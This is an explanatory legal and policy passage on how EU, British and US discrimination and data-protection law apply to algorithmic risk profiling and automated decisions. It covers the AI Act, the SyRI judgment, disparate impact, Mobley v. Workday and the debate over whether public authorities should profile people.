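In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Telling her how far a change in her data would have changed the result could be enough. A company that invokes trade secrets must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both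 sides.

Such an explanation resembles the Rotterdam test in which reporters changed one man's traits and saw his rank change. A claimant could learn from it that irregular working hours had raised her score. To argue indirect discrimination, she would still need group figures showing that irregular hours were three times as common in her group.

#### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new Article 22 would let companies rely on the contract exception even when a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services. It also opposed new grounds for refusing people access to their data, because access requests help uncover discrimination. Turki reports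 in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026) that the European Trade Union Institute reached a similar conclusion about employees. Uber drivers, for instance, have used access requests to defend their rights at work.

Member states resisted parts of the proposal. Their first compromise draft appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). White's summary of the position they agreed in October 2026 does not mention Article 22. Parliament had not settled its own position by then. The current Article 22 applies until an amendment takes effect.

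### The SyRI judgment

People can also challenge a profiling system without proving that it treated any group worse. SyRI was a Dutch system that combined data from several authorities, including records on work, benefits, housing and debts, to flag people for possible fraud. The government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court found that the system was too opaque to verify, so the law did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy.

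The court noted that authorities had used SyRI only in "problem districts", and that the system might therefore link fraud to low income or a migration background. It could not check whether this had happened and made no finding of discrimination. It also left open whether Article 22 applied. The right to private life protects everyone, so it is useful to people whose only common trait is poverty. The judgment did not outlaw profiling, and the College cites it among several rulings that accept risk profiling in principle.

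### The AI Act

The AI Act is "a product safety legislation at heart", as Smuha writes in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*. It sorts AI systems by risk and sets stricter requirements for riskier ones. It does not replace equality law, and a system that complies with the Act can still discriminate.

A few uses of AI have been illegal since February 2025. One is social scoring, which means rating people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics and then treating them badly in an unrelated context, or out of proportion to what they did. A welfare office that cut benefits because neighbours complained about noise could fall under this ban. Another is predicting, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime.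 The ban concerns predictions about individuals, so it does not generally cover software that predicts where crimes will happen.

The Act calls another group of systems "high-risk" and allows them under conditions. The group includes systems for hiring, credit scoring, pricing life and health insurance, and deciding on public benefits. The College expects most risk profiles used in enforcement to count as high-risk. This is less certain for a model that only selects benefit claimants for a check, because the Act refers to assessing eligibility and to granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming benefits. Rules written entirely by people are probably not AI under the Act, so it would not cover DUO's three-input profile.

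#### Data quality under Article 10

Article 10 sets rules for how developers of high-risk systems handle training and test data. They must state their assumptions about what the data measure, which should make them discuss labels such as medical cost or "yes fraud". The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Developers must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, especially "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", as in a feedback loop, and take steps against them. The article does not specify how to measure bias or how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

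These duties were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For high-risk AI in regulated products, the duties apply from August 2028. If a type of system is already on the market before the deadline, the duties apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. The 2024 Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make their existing systems comply.

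#### Sensitive data for bias tests

The same regulation added Article 4a, which lets organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. The original Act allowed only developers of high-risk systems to do this. Since 27 July 2026, organisations that use those systems can do it too, as can developers and users of other AI. A city that buys a fraud model can now use such data to test the model itself, although the article does not require these added groups to do so.

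The use must be exceptional and strictly necessary, and all of these conditions apply in addition to the GDPR:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects them with measures such as pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
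- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why the sensitive data were necessary.

Because of the ban on sharing, a city cannot hand its file to outside auditors, but it could still run their tests itself, as Amsterdam did for Lighthouse Reports. Article 4a also does not supply missing data, such as the equality answers that DWP lacked. For profiles that are not AI, it is still uncertain whether the GDPR provides a sufficient legal basis for such tests.

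### The Dutch test for risk profiles

The College's framework turns equality law into a series of questions about ethnicity and nationality. It treats any selection for a check as a disadvantage, even if the person never notices it, because selection increases the chance of a penalty. It also treats everyone the agency could check as being in a comparable situation, because nobody is a suspect yet.

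A profile may never use ethnicity itself, even as one factor among many and even if statistics link it to violations. The framework bases this on a 2023 ruling by the Court of Appeal in The Hague against the Dutch border police, who had counted ethnicity among their reasons for stopping travellers. A profile may use nationality only if citizenship is relevant to the rule in question, as with sanctions against a particular country; a statistical correlation is not enough.

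The justification test applies to indirect effects. The irregular-hours profile from the earlier example would have such an effect if groups A and B differed in ethnicity. Of the 2,000 claimants, the agency checks all 800 who have irregular hours.

| Step | Question | Irregular-hours profile |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Does a group face more checks than under random selection? | Yes: 60% of B instead of 40% |
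| Aim | Is the aim lawful, and does it meet a real need? | Yes: recovering overpayments |
| Suitability | Does the profile find more violations than random checks? | Yes: 240 instead of 120 |
| Necessity | Is there no reasonable alternative that does less harm? | Depends on the alternatives |
| Proportionality | Do the benefits outweigh all the disadvantages? | Depends largely on the type of check |

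Suppose the agency could instead compare claims with payslips and check the 800 people with the largest differences. If this found 225 overpayments while checking 30 percent of A and 50 percent of B, the agency would probably have to switch. An alternative counts as reasonable even if it costs slightly more or works slightly less well.

Proportionality depends on how much the profile improves on random checks, how unequally it affects groups, how intrusive the checks are, whether they stigmatise a group and how serious the violation is. A home visit is more intrusive than checking a population register, and preventing an attack is more urgent than finding benefit fraud. The College thinks profiles with a substantial unequal effect on ethnic groups will very rarely be proportionate.

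Agencies also have to look for proxies before they use a profile, follow up warning signs and, where necessary, compare results statistically. Likely proxies include postcodes, language, the number of vowels in a name, donations to a mosque and a recently issued citizen number. One selection rule found at the Dutch tax authority combined high healthcare costs with surnames ending in "ic", which are common in south-eastern Europe.

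Under the framework, an agency cannot justify using a self-learning model if it cannot explain or reconstruct how the model selects people. The childcare benefits model would have failed this requirement.

The framework is the equality body's reading of the law, and courts may disagree. It goes further than *Jyske Finans* by recognising indirect discrimination without proof that one particular ethnic group is affected. It also describes fully automated risk profiling as prohibited, although Article 22 has exceptions.

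### British law

The Equality Act 2010 defines indirect discrimination much as EU law does. An organisation whose rule disadvantages a protected group must show that the rule is a "proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". But the British definition of race includes nationality. The higher referral rate for non-UK nationals under DWP's advances model is therefore evidence of a racial disadvantage that the department would have to justify.

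Claimants do not have to explain how a rule disadvantages their group, which helps when a model is hard to interpret. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants had to pass a test to be promoted. The pass rate of Black and minority ethnic candidates was 40.3 percent of the rate for white candidates, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court held that the statistics could establish the disadvantage without an explanation.

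The public sector equality duty also requires public bodies, before anyone complains, to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had broken this duty when it used live face recognition. The force had never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex, and the manufacturer would not reveal the training data. Although there was no clear evidence of bias, the force could not leave the checking to its supplier.

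The duty concerns how a public body reaches a decision, so a body that takes a disparity seriously can still decide to accept it. Poverty is not one of the Act's nine protected characteristics. Scotland and Wales have brought into force a separate part of the Act that requires certain public bodies to consider socio-economic inequality when making strategic decisions, but that part does not give individuals a right to sue for discrimination.

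Britain has already relaxed its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows significant automated decisions on most of the usual legal grounds for processing data, not just under the three exceptions. Organisations must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so the rules still apply when an employee merely confirms a score.

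### Which fairness measures these rules imply

The first stage of an indirect discrimination case usually compares selection rates, as demographic parity does. In the worked example, the rate in B is twice the rate in A. The law does not require the rates to be equal, but this gap obliges the agency to justify its model.

Predictive value matters mainly at the second stage. Half of the flagged people in the example had been overpaid, compared with 15 percent of all claimants, so the model is suitable for finding overpayments. Equal predictive value in A and B does not cancel the disadvantage to B. Similarly, DWP's finding that its referrals were about equally accurate for UK and non-UK nationals helps to justify the disparity but does not remove it. The figures for people aged 55 to 65 would be harder to defend because this group fared worse on both of DWP's measures.

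An honest claimant could argue that the law should compare honest people in both groups, which would make false positive rates decisive. The Dutch framework compares everyone who could be checked, although the burden on innocent people still counts under proportionality. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act specifies which comparison to use. The necessity test depends on what else the organisation could have done, so it is closer to the search for a less discriminatory model than to any single rate.

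The law also restricts how an organisation may close a gap. Setting separate thresholds by ethnicity would normally be direct discrimination. EU and British law allow some positive action to compensate for disadvantage, but within narrow limits. The legal status of reweighting is less clear, because the finished model does not use group membership. Article 4a permits using sensitive data to correct bias, but it creates no exception to the ban on direct discrimination.

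## What United States law requires

American discrimination law is spread across several statutes. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employment, and Title VI covers programmes that receive federal money. Other statutes deal with housing, credit, age and disability. They apply to computer scores as well as managers' opinions, and all of them forbid disparate treatment, even when accurate statistics support it. In *Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could not require women to pay more than men into its pension fund, although women live longer on average.

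Disparate impact is more contested. Since April 2025 the federal government has been removing it from its regulations, while some states have strengthened their own versions.

### The three steps of a disparate impact case

The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company had long confined Black workers to its lowest-paid department. It required a high school diploma for the other departments, and on the day Title VII took effect it added two aptitude tests. In North Carolina, where the company operated, 34 percent of white men had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. White employees hired before the diploma rule did the same jobs well without a diploma. The Court held that the requirements were unlawful, whatever the company had intended, because the company had not shown that they measured the ability to do the work.

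Congress wrote the disparate impact test into Title VII in 1991. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people apply to an employer that uses a score from a machine-learning model to decide whom to interview.

| Step | Who must prove it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity | Applicants | The score invites 300 white applicants (30%) and 180 Black applicants (18%). |
| Business necessity | Employer | Do people with high scores do this particular job better? |
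| Less discriminatory alternative | Applicants | A second score invites 260 (26%) and 220 (22%), and the people it picks do the job equally well. |

The first step is easy here, because the four-fifths ratio is 0.6 and the gap is far too large to be due to chance. Applicants must normally also identify the specific practice that causes the disparity. With hundreds of inputs, identifying the responsible one could be impossible, but Title VII lets them challenge a decision process as a whole if they show that nobody can separate its elements.

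At the second step, the employer's defence depends largely on the label, meaning the outcome the model was trained to predict. Barocas and Selbst pointed out that a learned model is designed to predict something well, so an employer can almost always show a correlation. If courts accept any correlation, the defence will nearly always succeed. If they ask whether the label matters for the job, an employer whose score predicts supervisors' ratings would also have to show that those ratings matter for the job.

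An employer that passes the second step still loses if it refuses to adopt the alternative score. Applicants rarely have the data to find such an alternative, but the developer could have looked for one by retraining the model.

The disparate impact test is easier for employers to meet in age cases. Under *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), an employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and it need not choose the least discriminatory method. In housing, the Supreme Court confirmed 5–4 in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. The Court added that a claimant must show that the defendant's policy caused a statistical gap, not just that the gap exists.

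### When a correction counts as disparate treatment

An employer that finds a disparity in its own results can break the law by acting on it. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters promotion exams. White candidates passed at nearly twice the rate of Black candidates, and no Black candidate ranked high enough for an immediate promotion. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit, and a group of white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that discarding the results was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have been liable for disparate impact if it had used them.

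Pauline Kim, a scholar of employment law, rejected some lawyers' reading of *Ricci* as a warning against any correction that takes race into account in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017). The firefighters had studied for the exam and taken it before the city changed the rules. Applicants have no comparable claim to a hiring model that is still in development. The Court also said that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it so that people of all races have a fair opportunity. On this reading, the employer in the example may switch to the second score for future applicants but should not rescore people who have already received their results.

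Deborah Hellman goes further in her article defending error rates. She argues that a model may sometimes use race to decide how much weight to give other facts without treating anyone worse because of race, much as the imagined car insurer did when it stopped overcharging drivers of red cars.

Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex. The legal status of reweighting training data is unclear, as it is in Europe. Replacing a distorted label is legally safer because an employer can justify it without mentioning race.

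### The federal retreat

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability in all contexts as far as possible (Harrold, *HUD Proposes Eliminating Disparate Impact Regulations*). How much of that liability an agency can eliminate depends on where it comes from.

| Area | Source of disparate impact liability | Federal change | Private lawsuits |
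|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Title VII itself | The order tells enforcement agencies to stop using it | Still possible |
| Housing | The Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court read it in 2015 | Proposal of January 2026 to rescind the housing department's rules | Still possible |
| Credit | Regulation B and lower courts' reading of the statute | Rule in effect since 21 July 2026 | Uncertain |
| Federally funded programmes | Departments' own regulations under Title VI | Several departments have rescinded theirs | Impossible since a 2001 Supreme Court ruling |

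An agency cannot repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court, so job applicants keep their rights under Title VII. But they have lost the support of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The agency had backed a lawsuit against the software company Workday and later deleted its guidance on AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

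The retreat has the greatest effect under Title VI, because only the departments could enforce its disparate impact rules. The Justice Department rescinded its rules in December 2025 (National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*). The Transportation Department followed in June 2026 (Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*) and the Education Department in July (ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*). Public benefit programmes often depend on federal money. If the department funding a programme has no disparate impact rule, a claimant wrongly flagged by a fraud score has little federal protection against disparate impact by race.

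#### Credit and housing

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued amendments to Regulation B, its credit rule, on 22 April 2026. It had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). The new rule states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. It also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying. The consumer lawyers' group NCLC argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that the rule practically ends for-profit lenders' special programmes for disadvantaged groups.

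Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) points out that the bureau had already stopped looking for disparate impact when it supervised lenders. Lawsuits cannot easily replace that supervision, because a borrower sees only her own refusal, while an examiner can compare a lender's decisions on thousands of applications.

The Supreme Court has never ruled on the bureau's reading of the statute, and courts may reject it. The statute protects lenders that follow the bureau's rules in good faith, even if a court later strikes those rules down.

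Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and the advocacy group Rise Economy brought the first (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B*, 2026). Businesses that help lenders find and reduce bias in credit models joined them (Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*). The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations filed the second in Massachusetts, as Rouzer announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

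The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has moved more slowly. It first set out a disparate impact test in regulations in 2013, two years before *Inclusive Communities*, according to NCSHA's *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule*. On 14 January 2026 it proposed rescinding those regulations, but it does not appear to have issued a final rule. If it rescinds the regulations, tenants could still sue, but judges would have to work out the details of the test without them, as Lehman notes in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (2026).

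#### The argument over the retreat

Supporters of the retreat from disparate impact say that equal treatment "guarantees equality of opportunity, not outcomes", in the words of the executive order quoted in Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026). According to the order, disparate impact makes any difference in outcomes look like discrimination, so businesses balance their workforces by race to avoid lawsuits. This would mean treating people differently because of race, which civil rights law exists to prevent. HUD also argues that courts, not agencies, should say what the Fair Housing Act means.

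Opponents answer that a neutral rule can exclude people as effectively as an openly discriminatory one, and that hardly anyone can prove intent. They also criticize the government's reasoning. According to the complaint quoted in National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*, the CFPB did not change its cost-benefit analysis in response to thousands of comments. The bureau had acknowledged that it often lacked the data to quantify the rule's effects.

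The order's description fits only the first step of the test. An employer with a large disparity can keep using its score if the score predicts good work and nobody finds a fairer alternative. The worry about racial balancing has some basis, though, since New Haven discarded an exam because of the race of those who passed. An employer may also prefer to adjust its numbers rather than pay for a trial, even if it would win.

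A law that prohibited only intentional discrimination would not cover much of the bias that researchers have found in learned models. The American health score, for example, ranked Black patients below equally ill White patients, and this required no intent to discriminate. Such a law would put developers that never test their models in the strongest position, because they could truthfully say they knew of no disparity.

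### State and city rules

Fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 on housing, lending, employment, education and health care. They said that civil rights protections remained enforceable and that they would keep enforcing them, according to Smith in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026).

New Jersey has done most to preserve the old federal approach. In December 2025 it adopted rules that set out the disparate impact test under state law for jobs, housing, lending and other areas, and these rules cover decisions that rely on automated tools. In Illinois, employers have been liable since January 2026 if their use of AI has a discriminatory effect. They may not use ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected trait, and they must tell workers and applicants when they use AI for employment decisions.

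California's rules, in force since October 2025, confirm that the state's employment discrimination law covers automated decision systems. Employers must keep the systems' data for four years, which should help applicants prove a disparity. Courts can also consider whether an employer tested for bias, so an employer that chose not to test has a weaker defence. In October 2026, Connecticut barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026).

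Colorado has moved in the opposite direction. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in areas such as employment, lending, housing and insurance. The state postponed the law, then repealed this duty in 2026. A disclosure law will replace it on 1 January 2027, but knowing about a system does not give a rejected applicant the figures she would need to prove a disparity between groups. Colorado's ordinary discrimination laws still apply.

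#### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, employers in New York City may use software that makes or substantially assists hiring or promotion decisions only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must publish the selection or scoring rates for each sex and ethnic group, and for combinations of the two, along with the ratio of each group's rate to the highest one. They must also tell applicants that they use the software.

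The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software, although applicants could use that ratio as the first step of a Title VII case. The audit does not cover age or disability.

Few employers appear to comply. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices. The other employers may not all have been breaking the law, because it covers only software that largely replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own software does. An employer whose audit shows a large disparity therefore has a reason to decide that its software is not covered.

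Mills reports that penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but the city can impose them only for violations it finds. City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. A December 2025 state audit of the city's enforcement examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

### Mobley v. Workday

Employers usually buy their hiring software, and the best-known American case concerns whether the supplier can be liable for discrimination. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's recruitment platform and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. His CV lists a degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and a 1995 graduation date, so software could infer his race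 and approximate age.

Workday argued that it only sells software and that the discrimination statutes apply to employers. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent. Lin held that a supplier is an agent if employers have delegated a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or a program performs that function.

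She said that if an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not liable, because its product took no part in the decision. Workday's tools allegedly do take part, by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. She also described a hypothetical supplier that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employer would not know, so unless the supplier were liable as the employer's agent, nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination.

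The order let the disparate impact claims on race, age and disability proceed. One man's failure to get a job is normally weak evidence of a disparity, but Lin considered it enough at this stage that Mobley had received more than 100 rejections across many industries, with Workday as the common factor. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. She also concluded that Workday was not an employment agency, since Mobley had found the vacancies himself.

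#### From one applicant to thousands

Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), issued on 16 May, allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Workday objected that employers use its features differently and that applicants have different qualifications. Lin replied that the main question, whether the recommendation system disadvantages older applicants, has the same answer for all of them. Workday also warned that the group could include hundreds of millions of people, but Lin did not consider its size a reason to leave them uninformed. The standard at this stage is low, and the order did not find that the software discriminates.

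Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination act lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country have taken that view. Lin rejected it on 6 March 2026 (HR Dive, 2026), and in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). A higher court could still disagree with her.

In a ruling of 22 June 2026, Lin allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in the state. Maatman, Brown and Underwood conclude in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that other companies developing hiring tools in California may also be liable under its law, even when the applicants live elsewhere.

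In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action covering race, sex, age and disability. They cited testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday filed its opposition on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined.

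Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of those 15,000 people, and that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. If so, the rejections are much weaker evidence against the software than they seemed in 2024, because applicants were rejected whether or not a disputed feature was on. A better test would compare how the software scored older and younger applicants for the same jobs. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not do this for age because the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include applicants' ages.

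Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members would have to pursue their age claims individually, with little evidence beyond their own rejections.

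## Whether public authorities should profile people for risk

Discrimination law mostly asks whether an organisation can justify a profile's unequal effects. In *Automating Suspicion*, Amnesty International argues that in policing, migration and social security a public authority never can. The argument draws on a survey of 133 academic publications and has four premises:

- Nobody can measure a person's risk of committing a crime or benefit fraud, so no score predicts it accurately.
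- Records of past offences reflect past injustice, and a profile based on them targets the same groups again.
- A profile makes people suspects because they resemble past offenders, whatever they have done themselves.
- Statistical corrections share these harms out more evenly without removing them.

Amnesty International concludes that risk profiling by public authorities does more harm than its aims can justify and that states should ban it. The ban would cover simple written rules as well as learned models, even when an official makes the final decision. It would go much further than the AI Act, which bans predicting an individual's crimes solely from profiling or personality traits.

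A Dutch state commission, the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, had made a similar demand in May 2026. It found little convincing evidence that data-driven profiling works better than other ways of selecting people. The commission called on authorities to end their current uses and restrict new ones, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026). The member of parliament Beckerman asked the government to carry out the recommendations (*Motie van het lid Beckerman*, 2026). Governments elsewhere are still developing such systems. Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026) mentions a British project to predict who might commit murder.

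### Whether anyone can measure risk

Amnesty International is right that a score trained on arrests, or on honest mistakes recorded as fraud, does not measure anyone's tendency to offend. An agency can partly avoid this problem by predicting overpayments and treating them as overpayments rather than as fraud.

People are also hard to predict even from good data. Amnesty International cites a project in which hundreds of researchers tried to predict six outcomes for families, such as evictions and children's school results, using 15 years of data collected for research. None of their thousands of models was accurate.

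A risk score can be too inaccurate to predict what one person will do and still help an agency decide whom to investigate. Amnesty International's own figures on Dutch student grants are some evidence of this. When DUO selected students with its risk profile, it found irregular claims in 28 to 39 percent of cases, compared with 3.6 to 3.8 percent in random samples. Staff also helped choose whom to visit, so the profile may not be the only reason for the higher rate, and DUO lost some of these cases in court. But the difference is probably too large for these problems to explain.

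Amnesty International objects that more than 60 percent of the selected students had done nothing wrong. Selecting students by an irrelevant fact would on average do no better than random checks, so Amnesty is mistaken when it adds that almost any targeted selection will beat them if an offence is rare. Rarity does explain the large number of wrong flags. Suppose 370 of 10,000 students misuse the grant, and a profile flags half of them and 5 percent of the others. It flags 185 students correctly and about 480 wrongly, so only 28 percent of its flags are right.

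A hit rate of 28 percent may be enough to justify sending someone a letter, but not stopping their income. The stakes are higher still in criminal justice. The legal scholar Sonja Starr called the accuracy of risk scores used in sentencing "only modestly better than a coin toss". In 2025 the scientific advisory board of the Dutch police advised the force to stop making predictions about individuals. The police leadership rejected the advice, saying it could not ignore developments in AI.

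A correlation can be useful for prediction without being causal, as long as it lasts. Amnesty International argues that authorities should look for causes, and gives the example of ice cream sales, which rise along with drownings because both depend on the weather. But a beach manager who knew only the ice cream sales could sensibly use them to decide how many lifeguards to hire. Knowing the cause makes it easier to judge whether a correlation will last. Courts may also want stronger evidence when a protected group bears the burden. In *D.H. and Others v. Czech Republic* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights refused to accept scientifically disputed tests as a justification for placing Roma children in special schools.

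### Whether profiles must repeat past injustice

Insecure work, crowded housing and previous contact with the police are more common in groups that have faced discrimination, so a profile that uses such facts tends to select people from those groups more often. This is not inevitable, although Amnesty International says it is. In Amsterdam's pilot, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others.

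American tax audits show that racial disparities in profiling can depend heavily on what an authority is looking for. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues estimated taxpayers' race from their names and neighbourhoods, and found that the tax authority audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. They then used random audit results to simulate other ways of choosing whom to audit. Looking for the largest amounts of unreported tax would not have led to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers. Trying to avoid fruitless audits, or looking for wrongly claimed tax credits instead of all unreported tax, tended to raise their audit rate.

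This suggests that an authority can sometimes reduce a disparity by changing its goal while still using prediction. However, audits take longer under the new goal because the tax returns are more complicated.

### Judging people by their group

Even if a profile were accurate and its records were free of past discrimination, an honest student could get a visit because others with her age, education and address had broken the rules. Many people think this wrongs her because she is entitled to be judged as an individual. Starr points out that, for this reason, the US Supreme Court has rejected accurate group averages as a defence of race and sex discrimination.

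Frederick Schauer, another legal scholar, argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that nearly all judgement generalises, and that seemingly individual evidence often rests on a narrower generalisation. An airline that makes every pilot retire at the same age relies on averages. If it tests each pilot's reflexes instead, it still relies on how people with similar results usually perform.

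Schauer shows that generalising is not always wrong, but people may still have a more limited right to individual treatment. The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson, for instance, thinks that treating people as individuals means giving proper weight to evidence of the choices they have made. On this view, DUO may start from statistics but should take a student's rental contract seriously when she sends it. A system is harder to defend if it gives people no chance to correct what it inferred about them from statistics.

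Deborah Hellman offers two other explanations of what can be wrong with accurate generalisations. One is that they can compound an earlier injustice. Suppose an insurer charges victims of domestic violence more for life insurance because they are more likely to die young. The prediction may be correct, but the insurer is charging them more because of a wrong that someone else did to them. Checks based on irregular hours would also compound an injustice if prejudice had pushed people in group B into jobs with those hours. Hellman treats this as a reason against such a policy, but one that stronger reasons can outweigh.

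Hellman's other explanation, in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), is that some distinctions demean people by treating them as having lower moral worth. Whether a distinction does this depends on its social meaning, so it can demean people without anyone intending to. A home visit in which investigators count toothbrushes is more likely to demean someone than a request for a payslip. Neither explanation implies that all profiling is wrong. Both apply most strongly where authorities intrusively check poor people and migrants, and these are the areas that Amnesty International wants the ban to cover.

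Statistical corrections cannot answer the complaint about being judged by resemblance, because even with equal error rates, honest people are still suspected for what others did. In Amnesty International's *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders*, the researcher Alexander Laufer says that "there is no technical way to fix societal issues". That is true, but a technical change can still reduce the harm a profile does. With a more accurate profile, inspectors visit fewer honest people to find the same number of overpayments, and an agency worried about compounding injustice can give less weight to working hours.

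### Scores compared with officials' judgement

If an authority stops using a risk score, its officials may choose whom to check, and they can be biased too. DUO's staff widened the gap that its profile had produced. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein argue that human bias is harder to inspect than a model's. Officials may not know, or may not admit, why they chose someone. An investigator can examine a model's training data and goal, then change one fact about a person and see how the score changes. Reporters did this with Rotterdam's model, but nobody can rerun a caseworker's decision in the same way.

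This advantage exists only if the authority keeps the records and lets outsiders see them. The Dutch government could not reconstruct how its childcare benefits model had weighted each input, and Sweden's benefits agency refused to release its data. A flawed model can also affect every claimant in the country, whereas a prejudiced official affects only the people whose files they handle.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and others, is the best-known evidence that scores can beat human judgement. The researchers used records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City from 2008 to 2013, and trained a model to predict which would miss a court date if released before trial. Nobody knew what jailed defendants would have done, so the researchers estimated this from similar defendants whom judges had released. As a check, they compared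 strict and lenient judges, who received similar cases.

In the simulation, the model jailed as many people as the judges had, but missed court dates fell by 24.7 percent. Alternatively, it could jail 41.9 percent fewer people without increasing missed dates. Without restrictions, it would have slightly increased the Black share of those jailed. When the team required equal jailing rates for all ethnic groups, missed dates still fell by about 23 percent. A court that imposed this requirement would have to take race into account, which could be unlawful. Judges may also have been pursuing other aims, such as preventing violence, that missed court dates do not measure.

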